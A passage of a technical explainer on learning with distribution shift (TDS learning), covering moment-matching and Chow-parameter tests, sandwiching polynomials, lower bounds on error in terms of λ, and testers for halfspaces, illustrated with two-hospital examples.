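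An acceptance bounds the error over B's whole population, including future patients from the same distribution. It doesn't bound the error for any particular group, so with a 5% bound, the errors could all fall on newborns. The parameter δ limits the probability that the algorithm accepts *and* is wrong, so if it rarely accepts, a large share of its acceptances can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have patients so unusual that the algorithm accepts at only 20 hospitals. With δ = 0.01, as many as 10 of those 20 acceptances could be wrong without violating the definition. This hardly matters if the algorithm accepts most of the time.

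A rejection proves nothing about the error. Suppose the right rule is to treat patients aged 50 and over, the classifier learned at A treats those aged 51 and over, and all of B's patients are in their eighties. The classifier is right about every patient at B, but the algorithm may still reject, because completeness guarantees acceptance only when the two marginals are equal. Actual TDS learners often accept in other cases too, but a doctor at B who gets a rejection learns only that the algorithm could not certify the classifier from these data.

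### Losing the labels at B

In testable learning, the noise-free case was trivial because A could validate on fresh labels. B has no labels, so it cannot check A's classifier this way, even if the classifier comes from a perfect fit. A cleverer algorithm cannot always remove this difficulty. For convex sets and monotone functions, Klivans and colleagues prove that noise-free TDS learning takes time 2^Ω(d), while ordinary PAC learning takes 2 to a power of about √d.

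For some classes, though, noise-free TDS learning appears easier than agnostic learning. With Gaussian training inputs, a noise-free TDS learner for general halfspaces runs in time d to a power of order log(1/ε), far less than the d to the power 1/ε² that agnostic learning is believed to need. The gap is even larger for parity functions, whose label depends on whether an odd number of entries in a fixed set of yes-or-no entries are "yes". Noise-free TDS learning of parities takes polynomial time, while agnostic learning is believed to take nearly exponential time.

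The missing labels also make it harder to lower a learner's failure probability, which is usually routine. Suppose a TDS learner fails with probability 0.1, and B would like 0.001. With labels from the right distribution, B could run the learner several times on fresh data and keep the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on held-back patients. Without them, B cannot tell which run went best, so Klivans and colleagues use a vote. They run the learner T times, with T of order log(1/(εδ)), and reject if most of the runs reject. Otherwise they take the first T/2 classifiers from runs that accepted and predict each patient's label by majority vote.

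The vote makes the error bound four times as large. Let b = ψ(λ) + ε be the bound for a single run, and call a run good if its classifier meets that bound. Call a patient hard if the classifier from a random good run gets that patient wrong with probability above 1/3. Hard patients make up at most 3b of the population, since otherwise they alone would push the average error of good runs above b. For any other patient, a run's classifier is right with probability at least 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6, according to the proof. (Strictly, the share of good runs among those that accept can be a bit lower than 0.9, about 0.8 if only half of the runs accept, but 0.8 × 2/3 is still above one half.) The probability that the majority gets such a patient wrong therefore shrinks exponentially as T grows. With enough runs, these patients add at most b to the error, except with probability δ, so the total is at most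 4b.

In the realizable setting the factor of four matters little, because the learner can start with an ε four times smaller. In the agnostic setting the factor also multiplies the part of the bound that depends on λ, which more data cannot reduce.

### How much of λ is unavoidable

With unlimited computing time, the discrepancy-based learner described earlier reaches error 2λ + ε. For halfspaces, it only has to test whether the estimated discrepancy is small. For richer classes, the estimate may be far from the true discrepancy if the class can fit noise on B's records, so Klivans and colleagues have the learner also compute the Rademacher complexity of the class on those records and reject if it is large. If B's marginal equals A's, the true discrepancy is 0 and the complexity at B is the same as at A, where the theorem assumes it is small, so the learner accepts.

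If some function in C fits the training distribution perfectly, the certified error improves to λ + ε. Unlike the older bounds, the result has no distance term. When the distance is large, B gets a rejection instead of a weaker guarantee.

If the class C contains the opposite of each of its functions, no TDS learner can guarantee an error bound that multiplies λ by less than 1. Klivans and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a learner guaranteed an error of at most 0.8λ + 0.04, with δ = 0.01. In both of the earlier worlds, B's patients have the same marginal as A's. Their labels follow A's rule, which belongs to C, in one world and reverse it in the other.

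1. In the first world, λ = 0. By completeness and soundness together, with probability at least 98% the learner accepts and outputs a classifier that errs on at most 4% of B's patients. Since the hospitals are identical, it also errs on at most 4% of A's.
2. In the second world, λ = 1. The marginals are still equal, so the learner still has to accept, and its guarantee limits the error at B to 84%. A classifier that is wrong on at most 84% of patients with flipped labels is wrong on at least 16% with the original ones. So with probability at least 98%, the output errs on at least 16% of A's patients.

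The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so its output's error at A would have to be at most 4% with probability 98% and also at least 16% with probability 98%. This is impossible, so no such learner exists. The same calculation works for any multiple below 1 once ε is small enough.

The argument also works when λ is small. Let B's labels be the opposite of A's only for patients between 40 and 45, who make up 10% of each population. Every classifier is wrong about each of these patients at exactly one of the two hospitals, so λ = 0.1. A learner that errs on at most ε of patients when the hospitals follow the same rule must err on at least 10% − ε of patients at B when the labels differ this way. The inputs are the same at both hospitals, so no test of B's records could detect the change.

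For a learner with unlimited computing time, the best possible multiple of λ therefore lies between 1 and 2. Efficient learners may need a larger multiple. The polynomial-time TDS learner for homogeneous halfspaces has error O(λ) + ε, and its proof doesn't specify the constant.

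## How do matching moments certify a low test error?

Klivans and colleagues gave a TDS learner that works for many concept classes, including decision trees and intersections of halfspaces. It compares the moments of B's records with those of the training marginal, then fits a polynomial to A's labels. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's tester made a similar comparison for A's own records.

The learner knows the training marginal D, for example the standard Gaussian. The user also fixes a degree k and a limit M on the size of a polynomial's coefficients. The algorithm has four steps:

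1. Take every product of at most 2k coordinates, counting repetitions, and average it over B's records.
2. Reject if any of these averages differs from its value under D by more than a small threshold Δ.
3. Otherwise, look at all polynomials of degree at most k whose coefficients are at most M in absolute value. Find the one with the smallest average squared error, (y − p(x))², on A's labeled records, and call it p̂.
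4. Accept, and output the classifier sign(p̂(x)).

Apart from the limit on the coefficients, step 3 is ordinary least-squares regression with one column for each product of coordinates. The fit doesn't use B's records, so the certificate depends on step 2 and on a degree k that suits the concept class.

### What a low degree can miss

Suppose a record is a single number and D is the standard Gaussian. The table compares D with two other distributions that B's records might follow. The odd moments of all three are 0.

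| | Standard Gaussian | +1 or −1, equally likely | −√3, 0 or √3, with probabilities 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of x² | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of x⁴ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of x⁶ | 15 | 1 | 9 |
| Average absolute value of x | 0.798 | 1 | 0.577 |
| Probability that x is at least 1 in absolute value | 0.317 | 1 | 0.333 |

A test that stops at degree 3 would accept the fair ±1 variable, even though |x| ≥ 1 has probability 1 under that variable and only 0.317 under the Gaussian. A classifier with a low error at A can then have a high error at B. Suppose the right rule is to treat only patients whose x is within 0.05 of +1 or −1. They make up 4.8% of A's patients and all of B's, so a classifier that never treats anyone has an error of 4.8% at A and 100% at B.

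A test of degree 4 would reject the ±1 variable. But the three-point distribution in the last column matches the Gaussian up to degree 5, and a rule that treats only patients very close to one of those three points causes the same failure. A distribution on n well-chosen points can match the Gaussian up to degree 2n − 1, so if the concept class contains every rule made of narrow bands, no fixed degree is enough. A rule with a single cutoff can't pick out isolated points, and a moderate degree is enough for such rules.

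### Sandwiching polynomials

Klivans and colleagues make "suits the concept class" precise with sandwiching polynomials. A function f with values ±1 has ε-approximate *L2 sandwiching* polynomials of degree k under D if there are two polynomials p_down and p_up, of degree at most k, such that

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x, and E_D[(p_up(x) − p_down(x))²] ≤ ε.

*L1 sandwiching* has the same first condition but limits the average gap E_D[p_up(x) − p_down(x)] instead of the average squared gap. The sandwiching degree of a class is the smallest degree that works for all its functions. The inequalities must hold at every point, including points that D almost never produces, because B's patients may be there.

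For example, let f be +1 when |x| ≥ 3 and −1 otherwise. Then the polynomials p_down = −1 and p_up = 2x⁴/81 − 1 enclose f everywhere. The Gaussian's fourth moment is 3, so the average gap between the polynomials under the Gaussian is 2·3/81, or about 0.074. If the fourth moment of B's records is also 3, at most 3/81 of B's patients (3.7%) can have |x| ≥ 3, because x⁴ is at least 81 for each of them. So the classifier that always answers −1 errs on at most 3.7% of B's patients, however else their distribution differs from the Gaussian.

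The same example shows why L2 sandwiching is the more demanding condition. If we replace x⁴/81 with x⁶/729, the average gap falls from 0.074 to 0.041, but the average squared gap rises from 0.064 to 0.078. The new term is smaller for ordinary values of x but much larger for rare extreme ones, and squaring gives those extremes more weight.

### The transfer lemma

The learner never computes p_down and p_up, since it doesn't know the true rule. They appear only in the proof, which uses them and a *transfer lemma* to connect p̂ to the true rule. Suppose every moment of B's sample up to degree 2k is within Δ of its value under D. Then, by the lemma, for any two polynomials p₁ and p₂ of degree at most k, with coefficients at most M in absolute value, the average of (p₁ − p₂)² over B's sample differs from its average under D by at most M²·d^(4k)·Δ.

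The square of p₁ − p₂ is a polynomial of degree at most 2k, so its average is a weighted sum of moments, and the weights are its coefficients. By a crude count, it has at most d^(2k) terms, each with a coefficient of at most M²·d^(2k). Each moment is off by at most Δ, so the two averages differ by at most M²·d^(4k)·Δ. If the learner sets Δ = ε′/(M²·d^(4k)), this difference is at most ε′, which is roughly a hundredth of ε.

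The test has to check moments up to degree 2k, although the polynomials only have degree k. Suppose 1% of B's patients have x = 10 or x = −10, equally often, and everyone else has x = 0. The first three moments are 0, 1 and 0, as for the Gaussian. But the average squared difference between the polynomials x² and 1 is 2 under the Gaussian and 99 at B. The mismatch first appears in the fourth moment, which is 100 instead of 3.

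### From the lemma to an error bound

Let f* be the function in the class that achieves the joint error λ, and let λ_train and λ_test be its errors at A and B. The *distance* between two functions is the square root of their average squared difference, and it obeys the triangle inequality. The proof bounds the distance between f* and p̂ on B's sample.

1. The output's error at B is at most λ_test plus the probability that the output disagrees with f*. With enough records, that probability is close to the share of B's sample on which they disagree.
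2. Wherever sign(p̂) disagrees with f*, the value of p̂ is on the other side of 0 from f* = ±1, so the two differ by at least 1. The share of disagreements is therefore at most the squared distance between f* and p̂ on B's sample.
3. That distance is at most the distance from f* to p_down plus the distance from p_down to p̂. Since f* lies between p_down and p_up, the distance from f* to p_down is at most the distance from p_up to p_down.
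4. Both remaining distances are between polynomials, so the transfer lemma applies. Replacing B's sample with D costs at most √ε′ for each.
5. Under D, the distance from p_up to p_down is at most √ε′ by the sandwiching condition. To bound the distance from p_down to p̂, we go through f* and A's labels. The labels differ from f* for a share λ_train of patients, each time by 2, so their distance from f* is 2√λ_train. The least-squares fit p̂ is about as close to the labels as p_down is, or closer, which is again 2√λ_train plus small terms. Altogether p̂ is within 4√λ_train of p_down, plus a few multiples of √ε′.
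6. Squaring the total gives at most 32·λ_train plus a multiple of ε′, because (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b².

The error at B is therefore at most λ_test + 32·λ_train + ε, which is at most 32λ + ε, the bound in the theorem. Completeness holds because, if B's marginal equals D, the moments of a large enough sample are all within Δ of D's moments, so the learner accepts. For Gaussian inputs, or inputs whose entries are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, the running time is d^O(k).

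In the realizable setting, the factor of 32 makes no difference. With noise, the bound 32λ exceeds 100% once λ passes about 3.1%, which makes the certificate useless. The version with separate terms is somewhat better because it counts B's share of the joint error only once. If the best function errs on 1% of patients at each hospital, the certified error is 33% + ε instead of 64% + ε.

### Why absolute error does not transfer

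For some classes, the known L1 sandwiching polynomials have much lower degree than the known L2 ones. A proof that used average absolute differences instead of squared ones could take advantage of this, but the absolute value of p₁ − p₂ is not a polynomial, so matching moments does not control its average. For example, three distributions in the table above have the same first three moments, but the average absolute value of x ranges from 0.577 to 1 among them.

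The gap between p_up and p_down is never negative, so it equals its absolute value, and its average transfers. This argument fails for the difference between p̂ and p_down, because p̂ may cross p_down at unknown points. In ordinary testable learning, L1 sandwiching is enough because the learner has labels from the distribution it will be judged on. If some low-degree polynomial has low error there, the learner can find a good one by fitting those labels, but it can't do this on B because B has no labels.

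Chandrasekaran and colleagues solved this problem by changing the test. First A trains any classifier f̂. Then B's test checks two averages for every product of at most ℓ coordinates, where ℓ is the L1 sandwiching degree. One is the average of the product itself, which is a moment, as before. The other is the average of f̂(x) times the product, which is called a *Chow parameter* of f̂. The test accepts if all these averages are close to their values under the training marginal.

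The Chow parameter of degree 0 is the average of f̂, which gives the share of patients the classifier would treat. Those of degree 1 also depend on how the treated patients differ from the untreated ones, for instance in average age. Suppose f̂ treats exactly the patients with |x| ≥ 1. Its average is −0.365 under the Gaussian but +1 when x is always ±1. The Chow parameter of degree 0 therefore changes under this shift, while the ordinary moments first change at degree 4.

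### Why Chow parameters are enough

The proof starts from the product f̂(x)·f(x), which is +1 where the two functions agree and −1 where they disagree. The probability of disagreement is therefore (1 − E[f̂·f])/2, and it is enough to show that the average of f̂·f is not much lower at B than at A. For every x,

f̂·f = f̂·p_up − f̂·(p_up − f) ≥ f̂·p_up − (p_up − p_down),

because f̂ is ±1 and p_up − f is at least 0 and at most p_up − p_down.

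On the right-hand side, the average of f̂·p_up is a weighted sum of Chow parameters, and the average of p_up − p_down is a weighted sum of moments. If the test accepts, both averages are about the same at B as under D. Under D, the average of p_up − p_down is at most ε, and replacing p_up with f in f̂·p_up changes the average of the product by at most another ε. So the average of f̂·f is at most about 2ε lower at B than at A, and the rate at which f̂ and f disagree is at most about ε higher.

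The argument covers every f in the class at once, because the test involves only f̂ and the products of coordinates. The test therefore certifies that the localized discrepancy is small even when the neighborhood of f̂ is the entire class. The earlier hardness result doesn't apply, because the test only has to work for training marginals under which the class has low-degree sandwiching polynomials.

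The error bound then follows from the same triangle inequality as the discrepancy bound of Ben-David and colleagues, with ε in place of the discrepancy:

err(f̂; test) ≤ λ + err(f̂; training) + ε.

If A uses an agnostic learner based on polynomial regression, the training error is within ε of opt_train, the lowest training error in the class. The certified error is then λ + opt_train + O(ε). Since opt_train is at most λ, the certified error is at most about 2λ, the same bound the discrepancy-based learner reached with unlimited computing time. When the best function errs on 1% of patients at each hospital, the certified error falls from 33% to about 3%.

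The Chow test also has two practical advantages. It works with any classifier f̂, including a neural network that A trained years ago, whereas the moment-matching learner has to output the sign of a polynomial. And because f̂ stays fixed, B can reduce the failure probability by repeating only the test on fresh records and taking the majority result. A vote among several classifiers would increase the error bound fourfold.

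### Running times

Both algorithms take time roughly d raised to the sandwiching degree, so finding low-degree sandwiching polynomials gives a fast learner. The next table gives the exponent of d, leaving out constants and, in the entries with "about", logarithmic factors. The training inputs are uniform over vectors with ±1 entries for decision trees, formulas and circuits, and either that or standard Gaussian for halfspaces and their intersections.

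| Concept class | Moment matching, error 32λ + O(ε) | Chow matching, error λ + opt_train + O(ε) |
|---|---|---|
| General halfspaces | about 1/ε² | similar |
| Intersections of ℓ halfspaces | about ℓ⁶/ε² | similar |
| Decision trees of size s | log(s/ε) | similar |
| Formulas of size s and depth t | √s · (log(s/ε))^(5t/2) | (log(s/ε))^O(t) |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | no result | (log(s/ε))^O(t) |

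Decision trees give the simplest example of such polynomials. A decision tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions into leaves, each with a label. We cut the tree at depth k and put a new leaf at each cut, labeled +1 to build p_up and −1 to build p_down. Each path through the shortened tree corresponds to a product of at most k factors, such as (1 + x₃)/2, so both functions are polynomials of degree at most k. They differ only on records that reach a cut, where the gap is 2. A tree of size s has at most s nodes at depth k, and a random record reaches each of them with probability 2^(−k), so the average squared gap is at most 4s/2^k. For a tree of size 100, k = 16 is enough to keep this below 0.01.

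Formulas combine yes-or-no entries with AND, OR and NOT, and their depth is the number of nested layers. A circuit may also reuse an intermediate result in several places. These classes benefit most from the switch to L1 sandwiching. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026), which extends the Chow idea to learners that reject single points, reports that the best known L2 degrees for constant-depth circuits are exponentially worse than the L1 degrees. For an OR of ANDs of size s at constant error, the paper's running times correspond to exponents of about (log s)² with L1 sandwiching and √s with L2. Going from size 10⁴ to 10⁸ multiplies (log s)² by 4 but √s by 100. The L2 figures are upper bounds, so L2 polynomials of lower degree may exist.

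Chow matching also gave the first TDS result for degree-2 polynomial threshold functions, with an exponent of about 1/ε⁹. At ε = 0.1, the exponent is about a billion, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

### Rules that depend on few directions

Many rules use only a few combinations of the entries in a record. A rule that combines three point scores depends on three directions in the space of records, even if the record has thousands of entries. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2026) proved new degree bounds for such rules in *Sandwiching Polynomials for Geometric Concepts with Low Intrinsic Dimension*. Their theorem requires that the rule depend on only k directions, which can differ from rule to rule, and that its boundary be *σ-smooth*, meaning that for every distance ρ, a random point lies within ρ of the boundary with probability at most σρ. A single halfspace with Gaussian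 inputs meets the smoothness condition with σ = 1, because this probability is at most 0.8ρ.

For Gaussian inputs, the L1 sandwiching degree is then at most of order σ²k³/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors. The general theorem covers every distribution whose tails in each direction fall at least as fast as exp(−β·t^(1+γ)) for some positive β and γ. It also covers L_r sandwiching for every r ≥ 1, which requires the average of the r-th power of the gap to be at most ε^r. The degree is at most of order

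(σ·k^(3/2)·r / (ε/2)^(r+1))^(1+1/γ).

The Gaussian has γ = 1, so the outer exponent is 2.

The proof replaces the jump at the boundary with two ramps, one bounding the rule from above and the other from below. The upper ramp stays at +1 wherever the rule is +1, then descends to −1 over a distance ρ outside the boundary. The lower ramp makes a similar descent inside the boundary. The two ramps differ only within ρ of the boundary, so choosing ρ of order ε/σ makes their average gap small and gives each a slope of order σ/ε. A theorem of Jackson then gives a polynomial, of degree of order (slope)·R·k/ε, that stays within ε of such a ramp inside a ball of radius R.

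Outside the ball, this polynomial may drop below the rule. Klivans and colleagues therefore add ε times a high power of 2‖x‖/R, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin. This term is at most ε within R/2 of the origin and large enough beyond R to keep the sum above the rule. The average gap stays small only if points beyond R/2 are very rare, which for Gaussian inputs requires R to grow roughly as the square root of k times the degree. Substituting this into Jackson's bound and solving for the degree gives σ²k³/ε⁴.

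The paper compares the resulting degrees with earlier ones for Gaussian inputs at ε = 0.1:

| Concept class | New degree bound | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| Intersections of k halfspaces | about k³ | k⁶ |
| Any function of k halfspaces | about k⁵ | exponential in k |
| Convex sets that depend on k directions | about k⁵ | none |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree q that depend on k directions | about q⁶k⁵ | at least doubly exponential in q |

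The new bound grows more slowly with k and q, but it may not be smaller when they are small. If the old exponential were exactly 2^k, for instance, k⁵ would be smaller only from k = 23. The dependence on ε can also be worse than before. For a single halfspace, the new theorem gives a degree of order 1/ε⁴, compared with about 1/ε² from the older construction.

Combining the new bounds with the Chow test gives a TDS learner for convex sets that depend on k directions. It runs in time d^poly(k/ε), works in the agnostic setting and has certified error λ + opt_train + ε. The grid-based learner described earlier is faster when d is large, but it works only in the realizable setting.

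### The cost of checking every moment

Records with 100 entries have 4,598,126 monomials (products of coordinates, including the constant) of degree at most 4. Step 1 uses an average for each of them when the learner fits a quadratic polynomial, which has 5,151 coefficients. A computer can handle this, but for a cubic the test goes up to degree 6 and needs 1.7 billion averages, and for a polynomial of degree 4 it needs about 350 billion. The Chow test needs fewer averages for polynomials of the same degree because it doesn't have to double the degree. For quadratic sandwiching polynomials, it compares about 10,300 averages, half of them moments and half Chow parameters. Both tests also require the averages to match very closely, so harmless differences between hospitals can cause a rejection.

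Quadratics are rarely enough, though. For halfspaces at ε = 0.1, the exponent in the running-time table suggests a degree of about 100, and a polynomial of degree 100 in 100 variables has about 10^59 coefficients. Better sandwiching polynomials can't lower the degree much because, as Klivans and colleagues point out, any polynomial that approximates halfspaces to within ε under the Gaussian, even only on average, needs a degree of about 1/ε². Kernel methods, which the certificates for neural networks use, avoid listing the monomials. For a single halfspace, faster learners use the training labels to locate the boundary and then check how many of B's patients are close to it.

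## How is a single halfspace certified?

A homogeneous halfspace labels a record x by the sign of v·x, where the unit vector v is its normal. If hospital A's labels come from a halfspace with normal v*, A can compute an estimate v̂ within some small angle of v*. B's test then has to verify that no halfspace with a normal within that angle of v̂ disagrees with the halfspace defined by v̂ on many of B's records. These normals form a narrow cone around v̂, which is the neighborhood used in the localized discrepancy.

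A can measure error rates but not angles. Under the standard Gaussian, as in the wedge example, halfspaces whose normals are θ radians apart disagree with probability θ/π, so an error of 0.32% at A means an angle of 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree. For every log-concave distribution that is *isotropic*, meaning that it has mean 0 and variance 1 in every direction, the probability of disagreement is between two constant multiples of the angle. This is because the density in the plane of the two normals never exceeds a fixed level, stays above another fixed level near the origin, and falls off quickly far away.

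None of this applies to B, whose patients could all lie inside the wedges.

### Counting records near the boundary

The simplest test counts the records whose label is in doubt. For a function f in the concept class and a number r, Klivans and colleagues define the *disagreement region* as the set of points on which two functions in the class give different labels, although each disagrees with f on at most a share r of the training distribution. For homogeneous halfspaces and Gaussian training data, it contains the points whose label can change when v̂ tilts by an angle of up to θ = πr. These are the points with

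|v̂·x| ≤ sin θ · ‖x‖,

and for small angles sin θ is almost equal to θ. To check a record, B needs only its distance from the boundary and its distance from the origin.

In the noise-free case the learner works as follows:

1. A finds a halfspace v̂ that fits its labels, using enough of them to bring v̂ within a chosen angle θ of v*.
2. B counts how many of its records are in the disagreement region of v̂.
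3. B rejects if their share is above a limit somewhat below ε, and otherwise uses v̂.

Outside the region, v̂ and v* give the same label, so every mistake on B's sample is one of the records B counted. This makes the test sound for any test distribution. For completeness, A must choose θ small enough that the region has a small probability under the Gaussian, since otherwise B would reject even if its patients were just like A's.

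### How small the angle has to be

For records with 100 entries, an angle of 0.01 is too large, because the ratio v̂·x/‖x‖ is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√100 = 0.1 and so falls within 0.01 of zero with probability about 8%. Reducing that probability to 1% requires an angle of about 0.00125, which corresponds to an error of 0.04% at A. A then needs about eight times as many labels, because the number of labels required to learn a halfspace is roughly inversely proportional to the error.

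Any single halfspace at an angle of 0.01 disagrees with v̂ on only 0.32% of Gaussian records, so the region is 25 times as large as the disagreement it is meant to bound. It is this much larger because the count allows a different tilt for every record. A typical record with 100 entries is 10 units from the origin, and a tilt of 0.01 directly toward it moves the boundary there by 0.1. But v* is tilted in one fixed direction, and most records extend only about one unit in that direction, so the boundary moves by about 0.01 near them. In d dimensions, the region is about √(2πd) times as large as the disagreement.

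This factor is an example of the *disagreement coefficient*, a standard quantity in active learning, where the learner chooses which points to have labeled. Once an active learner knows that the true rule is close to f, labels outside the disagreement region tell it nothing new, so it can save labels if the region is small. The coefficient compares the region's probability with r:

κ(ε) = max over f in C and r > ε of P_D[disagreement region of f at r] / r.

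Klivans and colleagues use it to extend the counting test to other classes. A trains to an error ε′ with ε′·κ(ε′) ≤ ε/2, and B rejects if more than ε/2 of its records are in the region. This requires a method for finding the best-fitting function and another for deciding whether a point is in the region. For halfspaces with d = 100 and ε = 2%, κ is about 25, so ε′ is again 0.04%.

Active learning saves many labels only if κ(ε) grows slowly as ε shrinks, for example like log(1/ε). TDS learning can still work when κ(ε) grows much faster. If κ(ε) is 1/√ε, it is enough to train to an error of ε′ = ε²/4, which is 0.25% for ε = 0.1.

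For homogeneous halfspaces, the theorem requires (d/ε)^(3/2) training labels and d/ε + 1/ε² test records, up to constants and logarithms. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions come to about 32,000 labels and 1,100 records. The proof bounds the length of a Gaussian record with Markov's inequality, which is very loose here. As a result, it uses an angle of order ε^(3/2)/√d, about twenty times smaller than necessary in this example.

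### Noise sets a limit on the angle

Without noise, A can offset the factor √d by using more labels, but with noise it can't. Suppose the halfspace with the smallest joint error is wrong on 1% of A's patients. Even with unlimited labels, A may end up with a halfspace that differs from it on 1% of patients, which puts an angle of 0.03 radians between the two. The disagreement region then covers about 25% of a Gaussian population in 100 dimensions and nearly all of it in 10,000 dimensions, so the counting test would reject almost everyone or certify almost nothing.

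A better test has to use the fact that v* is a single halfspace. Write a halfspace at angle θ from v̂ as a tilt in some direction u, perpendicular to v̂. It disagrees with v̂ on a record only if the tilt outweighs the record's distance from the boundary:

|u·x| · tan θ ≥ |v̂·x|.

Now cut the space into slices parallel to the boundary, each of thickness θ, and number them 0, 1, 2 and so on outward on both sides. A disagreement in slice i requires |u·x| to be at least about i. By Chebyshev's inequality, this is true of at most a share s/i² of the slice's records, where s is the average of (u·x)² in the slice. If B's records behave like Gaussian ones, each slice holds at most 0.8θ of them and s is 1. Adding up the slices, with no help from Chebyshev in slice 0, gives a total disagreement of at most

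0.8θ · (1 + 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) ≈ 2.1θ.

The dimension has dropped out. Here are the three quantities for Gaussian records and an angle of 0.01:

| Entries per record | Disagreement with one halfspace | Disagreement region | Bound from slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32% | 0.64% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 0.32% | 8% | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.32% | 68% | 2.1% |

B doesn't know the direction u, but it can check all directions at once. The largest value of s over all directions is the largest eigenvalue of the slice's matrix of second moments, which a computer can find quickly.

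### The localized disagreement tester

Slicing also solves a precision problem that *An Efficient Tester-Learner for Halfspaces* describes. A polynomial-time moment test on all the records can determine the probability of a region such as a wedge only to within a constant, say 0.1, which is useless if the wedge should hold 0.3% of the records. But if the region lies in a known slice, one can count the slice's records directly and use moments only to estimate the fraction of them that fall in the region. If the slice holds 1% of all records and that fraction is 0.5, give or take 0.1, the region holds between 0.4% and 0.6% of all records.

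The paper's own disagreement test gives a bound of order θ when the reference distribution is Gaussian. For other strongly log-concave distributions (roughly, those with tails at least as light as a Gaussian's), the test gives a bound of order √k·θ^(1−1/k) and runs in time d to a power of about k.

Gollakota, Klivans and colleagues (2023), in *Tester-Learners for Halfspaces*, simplified the test and obtained a bound of order θ for all isotropic log-concave distributions. Estimating a separate matrix for each slice is difficult because some slices are nearly empty. With θ = 0.01, the slice three units from the boundary holds about one Gaussian record in 11,000. Their version instead controls all the slices together through the largest eigenvalue of one matrix. Dividing each record's contribution to the second moments by i², where i is its slice number, and averaging over all the records gives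 a matrix whose largest eigenvalue bounds the whole Chebyshev sum for every u. Nearly empty slices add little to this matrix.

For Gaussian records and θ = 0.01, this eigenvalue is about 0.013. Suppose 1% of B's patients instead lie 0.05 from the boundary and 100 units out in some direction u. A tilt of 0.01 toward u moves the boundary by one unit there and can change all their labels. These patients are in slice 5, so they contribute 0.01 × 100²/5² = 4 to the eigenvalue, and B rejects.

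The tester needs on the order of d⁴/(θ²δ) records, as a rough calculation shows. The matrix has about d² entries, and estimating its largest eigenvalue to within about θ requires each entry to be accurate to about θ/d. With m records, Chebyshev's inequality limits the chance that a given entry misses by more than this to about d²/(mθ²). Multiplying by the d² entries and requiring the result to be at most δ gives m = d⁴/(θ²δ). For d = 100, θ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, that is 10^13 records. The counting test at ε = 2% needs about 7,500, with constants ignored in both figures, so it is the better choice when the labels are free of noise.

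### A polynomial-time learner that tolerates noise

Klivans and colleagues use this tester to build a TDS learner for homogeneous halfspaces in the agnostic setting. The training marginal can be any given isotropic log-concave distribution, and the tester accepts every isotropic log-concave test marginal, even one that differs from A's. A runs an existing polynomial-time learner whose error is at most a constant times the lowest possible, plus ε, and estimates the error of the v̂ it returns on held-back labels. B uses that estimate to set the angle for the tester, runs the tester around v̂, and either rejects the test set or uses v̂ to label it.

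Let v* now be the normal of the halfspace with the smallest joint error λ. The proof uses the same triangle inequality as the discrepancy bound, but uses the angle between v̂ and v* to bound their disagreement at B. At A, they disagree on at most an O(λ) + ε fraction of patients, so the angle between them is also O(λ) + ε. If the tester accepts, the fraction of patients they disagree on at B is at most a constant times that angle. Adding the error of v* at B, which is at most λ, bounds the error of v̂ at B by O(λ) + ε.

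The halfspace with the smallest joint error may not be the best one at A, so the angle between v* and v̂ may be larger than estimated from the held-back labels. B can handle this by running the tester at angles ε, 2ε, 4ε and so on, which multiplies the computation by only about log(1/ε).

The running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the constant in front of λ is fairly large. Suppose the best halfspace misclassifies 1% of patients at each hospital and A finds one that is just as good. The two halfspaces can disagree on 2% of A's patients, so the angle between them can be as large as 0.063 radians. The Gaussian slice bound then limits their disagreement at the other hospital to 13%, so the certified error is about 14% before allowing for sampling error. The Chow test certified about 3% in the same situation, but its running time is d raised to a power of about 1/ε².

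### When the boundary is far from the origin

For general halfspaces, whose threshold τ need not be 0, the disagreement region can be very large. Suppose d = 100 and τ = √d = 10. Under the Gaussian, v·x exceeds 10 with probability about 10^(−23), so A will see only −1 labels. A halfspace with the same threshold and any other normal fits these labels equally well. Any record at least 10 units from the origin is on the positive side of one of these halfspaces, so it is in the disagreement region. Nearly half of all Gaussian records are that far out. A would need about 10^23 patients to learn anything about the direction of v, and this number grows exponentially with d.

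The difficulty starts well before τ = √d. At τ = 5, one patient in 3.5 million has the label +1, so a hospital with 100,000 patients will probably see none. The classifier that always predicts −1 is then almost never wrong at A, but it could be wrong about every patient at B if B sees only the rare patients whom the rule labels +1.

An ordinary PAC learner can ignore such a halfspace, because a rule that applies to one patient in millions hardly affects the error. A TDS learner can't ignore it, but B can measure how many of its patients lie far out in any direction without knowing which direction matters.

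### Two cases

Klivans and colleagues therefore split the problem by how rare the less common label is at A. Their algorithm assumes Gaussian training inputs and noiseless labels.

If the less common label's share of A's labels exceeds a fixed power of ε, A can recover both the normal v* and the threshold τ. A multiplies each record by its label and averages the results. In directions perpendicular to v*, the coordinates are independent of the label and average to 0, so the overall average points along v* and has length 0.8·exp(−τ²/2). A then tries different thresholds along this direction and keeps the one with the fewest mistakes. B runs the counting test, now allowing for small errors in both the normal and the threshold.

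How well this works depends heavily on τ. With a million labels and d = 100, the average has a random error of length about 0.01. At τ = 0 the true average has length 0.8, so the estimated direction is off by only about 0.0125. At τ = 3 the true average has length 0.009, which is less than the random error, and A would need about 8,100 times as many labels to match the accuracy at τ = 0.

If the less common label is rarer than the chosen share, A gives up on the direction and outputs the constant classifier. B compares the moments of its records with Gaussian moments, as in the general moment-matching test, but only up to a degree k of order log(1/ε). The constant classifier is wrong exactly where v*·x passes the threshold, and the bound from the earlier example with |x| ≥ 3 works for any even k:

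P_test[v*·x ≥ τ] ≤ E_test[(v*·x)^k] / τ^k.

The function (v*·x)^k is a polynomial of degree k, so if the moments match, its average at B is close to the Gaussian value for any v*. For τ = 5, matching second moments limits the error at B to 1/25, or 4%. Matching fourth moments lowers the limit to 3/625, about 0.5%, and matching sixth moments lowers it to 0.1%.

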